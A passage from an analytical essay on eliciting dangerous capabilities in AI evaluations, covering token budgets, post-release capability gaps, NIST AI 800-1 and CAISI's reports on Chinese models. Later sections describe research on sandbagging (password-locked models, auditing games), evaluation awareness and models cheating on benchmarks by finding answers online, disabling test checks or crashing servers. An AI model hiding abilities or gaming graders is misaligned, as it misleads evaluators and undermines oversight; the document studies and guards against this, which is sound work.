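If the success rate is still rising when the model reaches its token limit, the score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. If that score is already above the danger level, the evaluators can stop, because a larger budget wouldn't make the model less dangerous.

A low score on a rising curve is much weaker evidence. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the danger level is 45%, as in the invented security benchmark, the same trend would reach it at about 350 million tokens. At AISI's average price, that is roughly 70 dollars an attempt, which many attackers could afford. The curve might also flatten at 60 million tokens and never reach 45%. The evaluator can't tell, because she has no data beyond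 50 million tokens, so a verdict of "below the danger level" would hold only for attackers who use no more than that.

Longer tasks are more likely to run out of tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI found that when a task takes a skilled human ten times as long, the minimum number of tokens any agent needed for it was roughly 5 to 10 times as high, with a lot of variation. The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with less than 30 million tokens. An evaluation capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even for models that could do it.

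A small token budget can also make progress across models look slower. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes 80% of the time. On AISI's cyber tasks, the leading models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The 14-hour figure needs some caution because AISI says the longest task in that suite is 12 hours, so the estimate appears to extend beyond any task the models attempted.

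A flat curve is better evidence of a limit, but not proof. According to McFadyen and colleagues, a cap on turns, a time limit or poor handling of long histories can also make a curve level off. Evaluators can check for this by recording why each run ended. In the condition without feedback, 34% of TerminalBench runs used up their tokens, while 92% or more of the runs on the other four benchmarks ended because the model kept repeating the same answer. The stopping rule ended a run after three or more equivalent submissions in a row. This saves money, but another language model judged whether the answers were equivalent, and a mistaken judgment could end a run that was still making progress.

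### Setting the budget

NIST suggests approximating what a threat actor would spend. This is the most relevant budget for a misuse test, and it often implies far more attempts than evaluators run. If a criminal group would spend $5,000 on one valuable target and each run costs $10, it can afford 500 runs. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the group has a 99% chance of at least one success, provided that failures don't alert the target, while an evaluator who makes five attempts has a 5% chance of seeing one. Few evaluators can run 500 attempts on every task, but they can reserve that number for the few tasks that closely match the threat profile and treat five straight failures on other tasks as inconclusive.

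AISI notes that capabilities that are too expensive today may become accessible as token prices fall, so a token budget that matches an attacker's spending now may be too low while the model is still in use. This matters most for open-weight models, which stay available indefinitely. Falling prices can also change which targets are worth attacking. In AI 800-1, NIST recommends looking for targets that are not lucrative enough for skilled human hackers today but that automation might make profitable.

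The cost of a human expert is another reference point. An expert who charges 100 dollars an hour would cost 2,000 dollars for the 20 hours of The Last Ones. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens each cost less than 60 dollars. A run twice as long would probably cost less than 120 dollars, so 2,000 dollars would buy at least 16 of them. An attacker who can hire the expert has little reason to spend more than 2,000 dollars on a model. This limit doesn't apply to attackers who can't find an expert willing to commit a crime, and a model probably adds the most to their abilities.

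Irregular proposes a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI suggests calculating it at several budgets and looking for the lowest point. These invented figures show how it works:

| Token limit per attempt | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $0.50 | 1% | $50 |
| 10 million | $2.50 | 10% | $25 |
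| 50 million | $10.00 | 30% | $33 |

A criminal group with thousands of interchangeable targets would choose the 10-million limit because it gets the most break-ins for its money. A state agency that wants to enter one specific network would pay for the 50-million limit, especially if only long runs find that network's flaw. The lowest point on the curve is therefore a good budget for testing the first threat profile but too small for the second.

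When comparing models, it is natural to give each the same token limit. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its results comparable, and acknowledged that this lowered their success rates. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate time horizons. The newest models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks even with the limit. A low token limit can thus keep an aging benchmark useful for ranking models a little longer.

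Evaluators also have to decide whether to give models equal tokens or equal money. If model X costs 1 dollar per million tokens and model Y costs 5, then 10 dollars buys 10 million tokens of X and 2 million of Y, so comparing them at equal money rather than equal tokens favors X. NIST refers to costs, which suggests money, and money also limits most attackers. For tracking progress over time, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets across a wide range, since newer models often outperform older ones only at larger budgets.

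An evaluator only needs to test at the largest budget that any of her threat profiles justifies. She can calculate the score at every smaller budget from the same runs if she records how many tokens each run had used when it first succeeded, as McFadyen and colleagues did. The calculated scores are slightly unreliable if the scaffold tells the model how many tokens it has left, because a model given 2 million tokens may work differently from one that has used 2 million of its 50 million.

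## Allowing for capability that testing did not reach

Even if an evaluator removes refusals, tunes the scaffold carefully and uses the largest budget that the threat profiles justify, people will still get more out of the model after its release. NIST accepts this in the cyber appendix of AI 800-1, since no test with a deadline can reproduce everything that attackers and security researchers will try. The evaluator therefore has to add a margin to the measured score for capability that the test missed. Tests usually fall short because time and ideas are limited, but a model could also hide an ability, in which case the usual ways of estimating the shortfall fail.

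### The gap estimate in AI 800-1

In the cyber appendix, NIST suggests that organizations use evidence to estimate how much capability further elicitation could add after release, and include that amount when they assess the model. It suggests a larger estimate if existing scaffolds may not suit the model, for instance because the model differs fundamentally from earlier leading ones. This is sensible, because people build scaffolds around the habits of the models they already know. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol first scored low on ARC-AGI-3 with a scaffold that discarded its reasoning.

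For chemistry and biology, NIST adds that users may use tools that nobody considered before release, and that organizations may forecast how performance will rise as tools and scaffolds improve. It gives no formula or typical figure, and it says the field still needs better methods for estimating the size of the effect. In its September 2024 response to the first draft, METR had asked for fuller guidance on elicitation. The second draft added the cyber appendix, including its passage on later gains, and also cites METR's study of post-training improvements.

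In Practice 5.3, on release decisions, NIST separately suggests that developers consider a margin of safety, a buffer between the risk they have estimated and the risk they expect in the real world. The buffer can cover what threat actors learn after release about improving the model and getting around its safeguards. NIST recommends a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain.

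A developer can easily count the same thing in both the gap estimate and the margin of safety. The gap estimate raises the figure for what the model can do. The margin of safety applies later, after the developer has accounted for safeguards and the form of release. If a developer adds ten points to a score for future scaffolds and then widens its margin for the same reason, it has allowed for them twice. It is worse to leave them out of one allowance on the assumption that the other covers them, because the developer may then not have allowed for them at all.

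### Ways to estimate the gap

The easiest way to estimate the capability that testing missed is to extrapolate from the gains during the evaluator's own tuning. Suppose three rounds of work on prompts and scaffolds raise the score by 9, 4 and 2 points, so each round adds about half as much as the one before. If the last gain is g and every later round adds r times as much as the one before, all the remaining rounds together add g × r / (1 − r). With g = 2 and r = 4/9, that is 1.6 points.

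However, three gains are weak evidence that the ratio is steady. If each later round added four-fifths as much as the one before, the remaining rounds would add 8 points. The calculation also covers only more work of the same kind by people with the same ideas.

Evaluators can use earlier models to help estimate how much capability testing missed. They compare an older model's score at release with the best result anyone has since obtained from it. METR (2024) tried a version of this with agents built on successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It used a varied set of moderately easy tasks to measure how much the agents had improved over time through OpenAI's post-training, meaning further training and adjustment after a model's main training run. METR called the experiments preliminary and the estimates rough, and both models are now old.

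Later gains can be large. In the Palisade study described earlier, better scaffolding raised GPT-4o's score by 42 percentage points. That was a development score on an easy benchmark, so the gain is probably near the top of the range, but it suggests that an allowance of a couple of points may be too small.

METR uses such estimates to set the safety margin in its example evaluation protocol. It names two sources of later improvement: the developer's own work before the next round of evaluation, and malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if somebody steals the weights. The margin should therefore depend on how often the developer tests. A developer that retests every three months, for example, has to allow for three months of its own progress. Retesting can't shorten the period for a model with open weights, because the developer can't withdraw it.

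An evaluator can also build part of the allowance into the test itself. METR's elicitation guidelines already aim for a score that includes plausible further work, so an evaluator who follows them should need a smaller margin than one who tests the model with a plain prompt. She has to keep track of which improvements her score already includes to avoid counting them again in the margin.

### Converting gains into training computation

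Percentage-point gains carry over badly from one test to another. Suppose a new scaffold raised last year's model from 20% to 30% on a hacking benchmark. For a new model that starts at 37.6%, the scaffold might add the same 10 points, giving 47.6%, or it might multiply the odds of success by the same factor. The old model's odds went from 20:80 to 30:70, a factor of 1.7, which would raise the new model to 50.8%, a gain of about 13 points. Both forecasts use the same data, and neither method is obviously right.

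In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which NIST cites in its advice on margins, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed measuring post-training enhancements in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training computation to get the same improvement without the enhancement, as Eli and Joel explain in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*. Davidson and colleagues estimated it from published results for techniques such as tool use, prompting methods and scaffolds. Most of the techniques they surveyed helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have.

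If a benchmark score rises by s points whenever training computation doubles, an enhancement that adds d points has a compute-equivalent gain of 2 to the power d/s. These invented figures show two enhancements of equal strength:

| | Hacking benchmark | Biology benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained per doubling of training computation (s) | 6 | 2 |
| Points the enhancement adds (d) | 12 | 4 |
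| Compute-equivalent gain | 4 times | 4 times |
| Points to expect from a fivefold gain | 13.9 | 4.6 |

The last row gives the forecast. If outsiders improved the previous model within a year of its release as much as training it with five times the computation would have, the evaluator can expect similar work to add 13.9 points to the new model's score on the hacking benchmark and 4.6 points on the biology benchmark.

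To calculate a compute-equivalent gain, the evaluator needs scores for several models of the same family and the amount of computation used to train each one, which many developers don't disclose. Gains in one subject may not carry over to another, since a debugger helps a great deal with hacking but not with questions about cell cultures. Two enhancements worth a factor of four each may also overlap, perhaps because both help the model recover from its mistakes, so that together they are worth less than a factor of 16. Eli and Joel, who wanted to use the measure to forecast later gains, said that their write-up contained a lot of guesswork and published it to get feedback. The measure is useful for comparing past improvements, but a forecast based on it alone should have wide error bars.

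### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tunes a model in three rounds, which add 9, 4 and 2 points to its score. The model then scores 36% on a test set of about 140 tasks. Based on earlier models, she expects outsiders to add 10 points within a year of release. The danger level is 50%.

| Step | Adds (points) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Measured score after tuning | | 36% |
| More tuning of the same kind, if the pattern holds | 1.6 | 37.6% |
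| Gains expected after release | 10 | 47.6% |
| Allowance for error | 8 | 55.6% |

The measured score of 36% is 14 points below the danger level, but her best estimate of what people will reach within a year is only 2.4 points below it. The usual 95% margin of error for a score of 36% on 140 tasks is 8 points, and adding it to her estimate takes the total past 50%. Even if her forecast of the gain is exact, uncertainty in the measured score leaves a chance of roughly 28% that the model will end up above the danger level.

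The forecast isn't exact. If it could be wrong by 6 points in either direction, independently of the 8-point error from the choice of tasks, the combined error is √(8² + 6²), or 10 points. With only the original 8-point error, the model would have stayed under 50% after every allowance only if its measured score had been about 30% or less.

Four times as many test tasks would halve the 8-point error to 4, but the total would still be 51.6%. She would need about 1,500 tasks to bring the error below 2.4 points, and they would not make the 10-point forecast more reliable. In Practice 5.3, NIST lists other options when risk is too high or too unclear: adding safeguards, taking more time to get a more reliable estimate, or limiting the release. A limited release would be useful here because it would provide evidence about the most doubtful number in the table. NIST suggests forms of release that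 yield real-world evidence without presenting significant misuse risks.

A developer could object that adding every allowance in full would flag nearly every capable model. In the example, the allowances total almost 20 points, and many harmless models will score between 30% and 50%. The objection is much stronger if a flag automatically leads to a ban than if it leads to a staged release or another month of testing. Instead of hiding her caution in a single total, the evaluator could also report the 28% chance and let the people responsible for the release weigh it against the harm.

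The larger weakness is that a developer in a hurry can find wishful reasons to expect 5 points instead of 10. One remedy is in NIST's documentation list for risk assessments, which includes a comparison of past predictions with the actual impact of similar models, where that information is available. If a developer forecast 10 points for each of its last three models and outsiders found 9, 14 and 19, its next forecast should start from about 14. This works only if the developer wrote down its earlier forecasts and tracked what outsiders achieved.

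### Why a plateau proves little

The 1.6 points in the example apply to one kind of work and don't limit what another kind could add. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra, discussed earlier, show how large the difference can be. With the Standard harness, raising the reasoning effort from high to extra high added 4.5 points, and raising it again to the maximum added 3.4. Switching to the developer's own harness at maximum effort added 36, whereas someone who saw only the Standard harness results would have expected perhaps another ten from more effort.

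A plateau in prompt tuning means that the evaluator has run out of useful prompts, but fine-tuning, a missing tool or a longer budget may still raise the score. Before relying on a plateau, she should try at least one substantial change of a different kind, even a crude one, and see whether the score moves. If a quick round of fine-tuning adds 10 points to a score that had stopped rising, the extrapolation from prompt tuning was too low and she should discard it. If several unrelated methods all fail to move the score, she has a much stronger case that she is near the limit, though a method she never thought of could still raise it.

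A score also levels off when a model holds it down.

### Models that hide an ability

Sandbagging is harder to detect than refusal, which an evaluator can usually see in the transcript. A sandbagging model gives a plausible wrong answer or abandons a promising approach, so the transcript looks like ordinary failure. A developer might train a model to do this to pass a test, or the behavior might emerge from training unintentionally. To sandbag only in tests, a model also needs some ability to recognize that it is being tested.

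The second draft of AI 800-1 does not mention sandbagging or evaluation awareness. This may be partly because NIST wrote it about people who misuse models. But the definition of a dual-use foundation model that NIST quotes there includes evading human oversight through deception among its examples of dangerous abilities. Low scores are least trustworthy for a model with that ability, whether the evaluator is worried about criminals or about the model itself. NIST's announcement of AI 800-2 doesn't mention sandbagging or evaluation awareness either, though this is only weak evidence about the draft itself. The EU Code of Practice does address deception by models, as a later section explains.

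Researchers have studied the problem by building models with known hidden abilities, so they could check how much each method recovered. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform normally when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations of a task often recovered the full ability without the password. It could also unlock abilities on other tasks, even ones locked with a different password. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well, still often worked.

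*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced a kind of locked model whose hidden ability is harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the ability from both ordinary locked models and the more resistant kind, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, failed. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability from the resistant kind. An evaluator who checked her prompting method only on multiple-choice questions would have trusted it on code, where it didn't work on the resistant models.

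The UK AI Security Institute then ran a contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Methods based only on the models' answers failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model well. Prompting did not reliably recover the hidden ability, but training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently did. Training sometimes also raised the scores of models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove sandbagging.

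That last result is a problem for anyone who wants to accuse a model of hiding its ability, but a much smaller one for an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do. Suppose two models both score 30%, and a little training raises model C to 55% and model D to 42%. Model C may have hidden its ability, or the evaluator may have elicited it badly the first time. Either way, if the danger threshold is 50%, model C exceeds it and model D doesn't. The evaluator should use the trained scores and doesn't need to determine first whether either model hid its ability.

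Across the three studies, fine-tuning on the task was the most dependable method. NIST already lists fine-tuning as a way to maximize performance, so an evaluator who follows Practice 4.1 thoroughly will have some protection against sandbagging, even though the draft never names the problem. An evaluator who uses only prompts and scaffolds will have little. This is another reason to give outside evaluators the weights, or at least a fine-tuning service, because a helpful-only version on the developer's servers removes refusals but may not remove sandbagging.

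These results may not generalize. The researchers installed the hidden behavior by fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning may remove such behavior more easily than habits that a model acquired over its whole training. Demonstrations are also hard to obtain where they matter most. If a model's hidden ability exceeds that of human experts, nobody can write the correct example. In biology, writing one may be dangerous, so evaluators would have to train on a harmless stand-in task and hope that the effect carries over.

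Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but it does need successes to reward. A model that gets one answer in fifty right by accident provides 20 successes in 1,000 attempts, while a model that never succeeds provides none, even if it has the underlying capability.

An evaluator who cannot fine-tune a model can still look for scores that are inconsistent with each other. Suppose a model solves 80% of ordinary debugging tasks, and earlier models at that level found about 45% of planted security flaws. If the model finds only 15% of the flaws, the evaluator should look for the reason. The developer may have filtered the training data, or the model may be holding back on tasks that look dangerous. This check would miss a model that imitates a weaker one on all tasks, as the sandbagging models did in the UK institute's contest.

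The comparison with real-world use that NIST recommends also helps with evaluation awareness, because a customer's request doesn't look like a test. Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognize. A hidden string labeled as a flag is an obvious sign of a test. An authorized attack on a real computer system, which NIST lists among its examples of close matches to misuse, gives the model fewer clues. These tests take more work to prepare and are harder to score automatically.

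### When a model cheats

Cheating inflates a model's scores, as contamination does, but the way evaluators treat cheating also determines how much of the model's real capability they leave out.

In a write-up from late 2025, NIST describes what CAISI found when it used an AI transcript-reading tool to search its old test records. CAISI considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. One kind of cheating is solution contamination, in which the model gets information that gives away the answer. The other is grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the scoring software without doing the task.

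| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of runs solved by cheating (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (capture the flag) | Searched the internet for flags and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled the checks inside the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, an internal version (known software flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

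The models differ in some ways that the averages don't show. On the 40 Cybench tasks, NIST reports that GPT-5 found three solutions online, o3 found one, and the nine other models found none. Each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so a few such solutions could change a ranking.

NIST recounts that other evaluators had met the problem earlier. METR saw models modify scoring code. Scale AI found that blocking a website that hosts many benchmarks lowered models' performance by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic wrote impossible versions of common tests, which a model could pass only by cheating, and some leading models cheated in most cases. In that study, more capable models generally cheated more often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, describes the overall evidence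 on how often models cheat as mixed but finds that their methods become more sophisticated as models improve.

CAISI judges cheating by the evaluator's intent, not by whether the model understood that it was breaking a rule. This is the right standard for a measurement, for the same reason that an evaluator can use model C's trained score without knowing why its first score was low. The standard doesn't settle how to score a run that includes cheating. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. It solves 45 and fails 30 without cheating, and it cheats on the other 25.

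| Treatment of the 25 cheating attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 70% |
| Discard them | 60% |
| Count them as failures | 45% |

If the danger level is a 50% success rate, the scoring of the 25 tasks on which the model cheated determines whether it reaches that level. Counting them as successes assumes the model could have solved all of them without cheating, and counting them as failures assumes it could have solved none. Discarding them assumes its success rate without cheating would have been the same on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on hard tasks.

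METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how wide this range can become. METR's main measure of the time horizon uses a 50% success rate, while AISI's uses 80%. For GPT-5.6 Sol the estimate ran from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored cheating. METR fits a curve across tasks of different lengths, so changing how it scores the longest tasks can move the result a long way. Either end of the range would be a poor basis for a safety decision. The range mostly shows that the tests no longer separated the model's skill at the tasks from its skill at getting around them.

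In NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI suggests that evaluators find and discard cheating runs when they are rare. When cheating is common, it suggests having another language model check for rule-breaking attempts and mark them as failures. This suits product comparisons, because a model shouldn't score higher by ignoring instructions. In a misuse test, however, it biases the score downward, and underestimating capability is more dangerous than overestimating it. It is better to close the loophole and run those tasks again. If that is impractical, the evaluator can report the score with all cheating attempts counted as failures and with all counted as successes, then act on the higher score until she knows more.

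Some cheating is also evidence of a dangerous skill. On CVE-Bench, models took the target server offline with a generic attack instead of exploiting the particular flaw the task specified. The result doesn't measure their skill at exploiting that flaw, but it does show that they could take the server offline, which is all some attackers would want.

Cheating also interferes with elicitation directly. NIST's cyber appendix suggests choosing the scaffold that scores best on the development set, but a scaffold with open internet access may score best because it lets the model find the answers, and the evaluator would then use it in the final test. METR's advice on reading transcripts concentrates on failed attempts, where fixable problems are, but cheating is in the successful ones, so evaluators need to read both. CAISI found that occasional spot checks may miss rare behavior, so it had several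 AI reviewers examine each transcript and had people check what they flagged. It gave the AI reviewers the intended solutions and examples of what to look for. It started with reviewers that flagged too much, since people can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a case that nobody flagged. CAISI discussed these tools again in a later NIST post, *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

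Measures against cheating can hide capability. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, and in its cyber tests it lets models install software and visit approved sites. A real attacker has the whole internet, and NIST acknowledges that full access may be the most realistic way to measure the ceiling of a model's ability on some tasks. Rules in the prompt can also hide capability. CAISI's old prompt for CVE-Bench barred models from looking up additional information about the flaw, which ruled out downloading the program's source code. Human researchers often do this, and CAISI has since allowed it. An evaluator who has restricted tools or internet access to prevent cheating should count the restriction as part of the gap between her test conditions and the threat actor's, and allow for it as she would for a short budget.

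Explicit rules may have another drawback. CAISI's old prompt told the model that its actions would be monitored and that it would "fail the interview" if it looked up exploits, which made it plain that the model was being tested. Such rules help when a model cheats because it is confused about what the task allows, but they may distort the results if the model performs differently when it knows it is being tested. An evaluator can roughly estimate this effect by running part of the test with the rules and part without, both in an environment that makes cheating impossible, and comparing the scores.

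## How elicitation effort is reported, including by CAISI itself

An evaluator's choices about prompts, tokens and refusals affect a model's score, as do blocking a website to stop cheating and deciding how to count runs in which the model cheated. Readers can't see these choices from the score alone. Suppose two evaluators each report that a model solved 30% of a hacking benchmark whose danger level is 45%. The first spent four weeks on the test, chose among six scaffolds using separate tasks, removed the model's refusals, and found that the last week of work added one point. The second ran a default scaffold over the tasks in an afternoon. The first result is decent evidence that the model falls short of 45% and the second is hardly any, but a reader who sees only the 30% can't tell them apart.

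### What NIST asks evaluators to write down

Under Practice 4.1 of AI 800-1, NIST asks developers to record the tasks they used for each threat profile, the results, and a representative sample of the data. It also asks them to describe each evaluation in enough detail to reproduce it, including the prompts, the inference parameters (settings such as temperature) and any models that graded the answers, and to analyze how the tasks relate to the risk, with the analysis's uncertainties and limitations. In the chemical and biological appendix, NIST also asks for the tools the model could use, the number of runs and the inference parameters. In the cyber appendix, it asks for ablations.

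These requests are mostly about reproducibility, not effort. With a good description, someone else could repeat the afternoon's test exactly and get 30% again. To judge whether 30% is near the model's limit, they would need to know how long the evaluator worked, what the evaluator tried and dropped, and how much the last changes raised the score. Ablations provide some of this information, but only for elements that someone thought to include.

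In Practice 4.2, NIST calls for a record, for every red-team exercise, of the team's composition and expertise and of the resources, access and time it had. In Practice 4.1, NIST tells evaluators to account for any gap between their resources and a threat actor's, but it doesn't ask them to record their own resources. Adding the red-team item to Practice 4.1 would fix this with almost no extra work for developers, who presumably know how many people worked on a test and for how long.

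The last of AI 800-2's three sections covers analyzing and reporting results. In the narrower AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues want evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and to disclose the assumptions behind their statistics.

Objective 7 of AI 800-1 describes two levels of disclosure. Developers should give other companies in the supply chain at least as much detail as the documentation lists contain, where appropriate. They should also publish regular transparency reports, with as much detail about methods as they can disclose "without introducing risks to public safety". That limit is reasonable, because a scaffold that makes a model much better at hacking would also help attackers. But a developer could also use it to conceal a weak test. Even when the prompts stay secret, developers have little reason to withhold the number of hours, prompt revisions and tokens,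 or the gain from each round of work, because these figures would be almost useless to an attacker.

STREAM, a reporting standard that a group of researchers proposed in August 2025, tries to make such disclosure routine, starting with benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. The group consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and wrote a three-page template for developers to fill in. Among other things, developers are to report which version of the model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, and how they elicited its capabilities. The main benefit of a template is that it makes omissions visible, whereas a reader of an ordinary model report may not notice that it never mentions refusals. STREAM is voluntary, and a developer could fill in every field truthfully after a poor test, though readers would then be able to see that the test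 was poor.

### What the institute has published

The institute's first published tests, both joint with its British counterpart, covered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. NIST's AI 800-1 cites a finding from these tests that Python and bioinformatics packages improved performance on DNA and protein tasks. This comparison of runs with and without tools is close to the ablation that the cyber appendix recommends.

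CAISI's later reports evaluate Chinese models and compare them with American ones. The first, from September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. In December 2025, CAISI published scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and referred readers to the DeepSeek report for its methods. Three more reports followed in 2026, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 report was joint with the UK institute, AISI. The table shows what CAISI disclosed about the capability tests in each report.

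| | DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Basic ReAct agent from the Inspect testing toolkit | The same; on ExploitBench, a version tuned to match the benchmark's public one | Not disclosed |
| Tools | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Fine-tuning | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |
| Budget per attempt | 1 million weighted tokens; 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified | The same; 300 messages on ExploitBench | 100 million tokens on a simulated network; not disclosed for ExploitBench |
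| Attempts per task | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Ten on the network; not disclosed for ExploitBench |
| Refusals | Not disclosed | Outside filters off for US models; trained-in refusals left in all models | Outside filters off for US closed models; Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it |
| Stated caveats | SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'; one cyber score partly estimated | The same two; no model tested with its refusals removed | Few tests; one benchmark behind the overall cyber estimate; network has no defenders |
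| Aim | Like-for-like comparison | Comparison, with steps toward the maximum | Comparison, with steps toward the maximum |

By the standard of Practice 4.1, this is a mixed record. CAISI gives budgets and scaffolds for two of the three reports, and for GLM-5.2 it prints the mathematics prompt word for word. It never lists the tools, although its own appendix on chemical and biological risks asks for them. (AI 800-1 is mainly for developers, so CAISI isn't breaking its own rules. But AI 800-2 names third-party evaluators among its main readers, and CAISI is one.)

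CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, including one that preserves the model's internal reasoning between steps. Preserving this reasoning avoids the fault that lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3. To rule out configuration errors, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA, a set of science questions. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) adds a similar check on mathematics. It also explains that CAISI ran the model at reduced numerical precision because Z.ai appears to serve its customers that way. These checks are good evidence that the models were running properly, but they use question-and-answer tests, so they can't show whether the agent scaffold suited the models.

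### How many tries the models had

In its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI doesn't state how many times each model attempted each task, but readers can work it out from the error figures. If a model succeeds in a share p of n independent attempts, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3% with an error of 2.9 points. One attempt per challenge and 112 successes would give these figures. The results for the other three models that ran the whole set also fit one attempt per challenge. On one mathematics test of 30 problems, a score of 98.6% with an error of 0.8 points fits 207 correct answers out of 210, or seven attempts at each problem.

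So the models probably had seven attempts at each school mathematics problem and one at each hacking challenge. One attempt is enough for comparing models, since 285 challenges give a usable average without repeats. For assessing misuse, repeated attempts matter more in hacking than in mathematics, because an attacker can see which attempt worked. The 39.3% is the success rate for someone who tries each challenge only once.

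### What a weighted token is

CAISI's budget of 1 million tokens is not directly comparable to the 50 million that AISI allowed in its experiments on hacking tasks, because the two institutes count tokens differently. CAISI counts output tokens in full, new input at 23%, and all input, including text the model rereads, at 2%. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens, receives 400,000 tokens of new text, and reads 30 million in total because it rereads its record at every step, CAISI's weighted count is 200,000 + 92,000 + 600,000, or 892,000. AISI's count for the same run would be 30.2 million.

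The budget is therefore probably much larger than it looks. But each token read counts as at least a fiftieth of a weighted token, so no run can read more than 50 million tokens, and AISI found that recent models were still improving at about that level.

The weights roughly follow what online services charge. For GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI charges 17% of the output price for new input and under 2% for reread input. For V4 Pro, DeepSeek charges 50% and 0.4%. At those prices, the run in the example would cost about $3.40 with GPT-5.4 mini and $1.80 with V4 Pro. A group with a fixed budget could therefore run V4 Pro nearly twice as long, an advantage that a test at equal weighted tokens leaves out. CAISI reports cost separately, and found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, counting only the tasks that both models solved.

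### Like-for-like comparison and its effect on the results

In the V4 Pro report, CAISI says it controlled token budgets and scaffolding across all benchmarks "to ensure comparability". This is the right design for its main question of how far Chinese models are behind American ones. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro lags by about eight months. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

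Could weak elicitation explain the difference? CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school testing, to place models on a single ability scale. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success depends only on θ − δ. A gain of 200 points on CAISI's scale roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, about the same as GPT-5. Opus 4.6, released about six months after GPT-5, scored 999, so the American frontier advanced by roughly 33 points a month.

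If a scaffold built for V4 Pro raised its success rate on a typical task from 44% to 50%, its odds of success would rise by a factor of 1.27, or 42 points, and the lag would shrink by a little over a month. To close the whole eight-month lag, the scaffold would have to add about 265 points, raising the success rate from 44% to 78%, with no corresponding gain for the American models. Palisade's work on GPT-4o produced a gain of that size in 2024, but better scaffolds would presumably help the American models as well. The finding that V4 Pro was behind is therefore fairly safe, but the choice of scaffold alone could easily put the eight-month figure off by a month or two.

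CAISI offers another explanation, that DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI committed to its own suite beforehand and included two held-out task sets, one on software and one on abstract reasoning. V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.6 on both. Both explanations may be partly right, and the published results are not enough to tell them apart.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* was more skeptical. It said CAISI probably had a political agenda and pointed to an independent index in which the gap between the two countries had stayed about constant. The suspicion has some basis. When NIST released the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that it showed "American AI dominates". An institute that wanted to support this message could put less effort into eliciting the Chinese models' capabilities, and nobody could tell from the scores.

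The evidence in the reports points the other way. CAISI used the developers' recommended settings, and for mathematics it gave GLM-5.2 a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. Without this prompt, its scores were 5–10% lower. This large difference is the only result resembling an ablation in the three 2026 reports. On a set of Stanford Math Tournament problems, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8%, second among the five models in the table, and a loss of five to ten points would have put it last.

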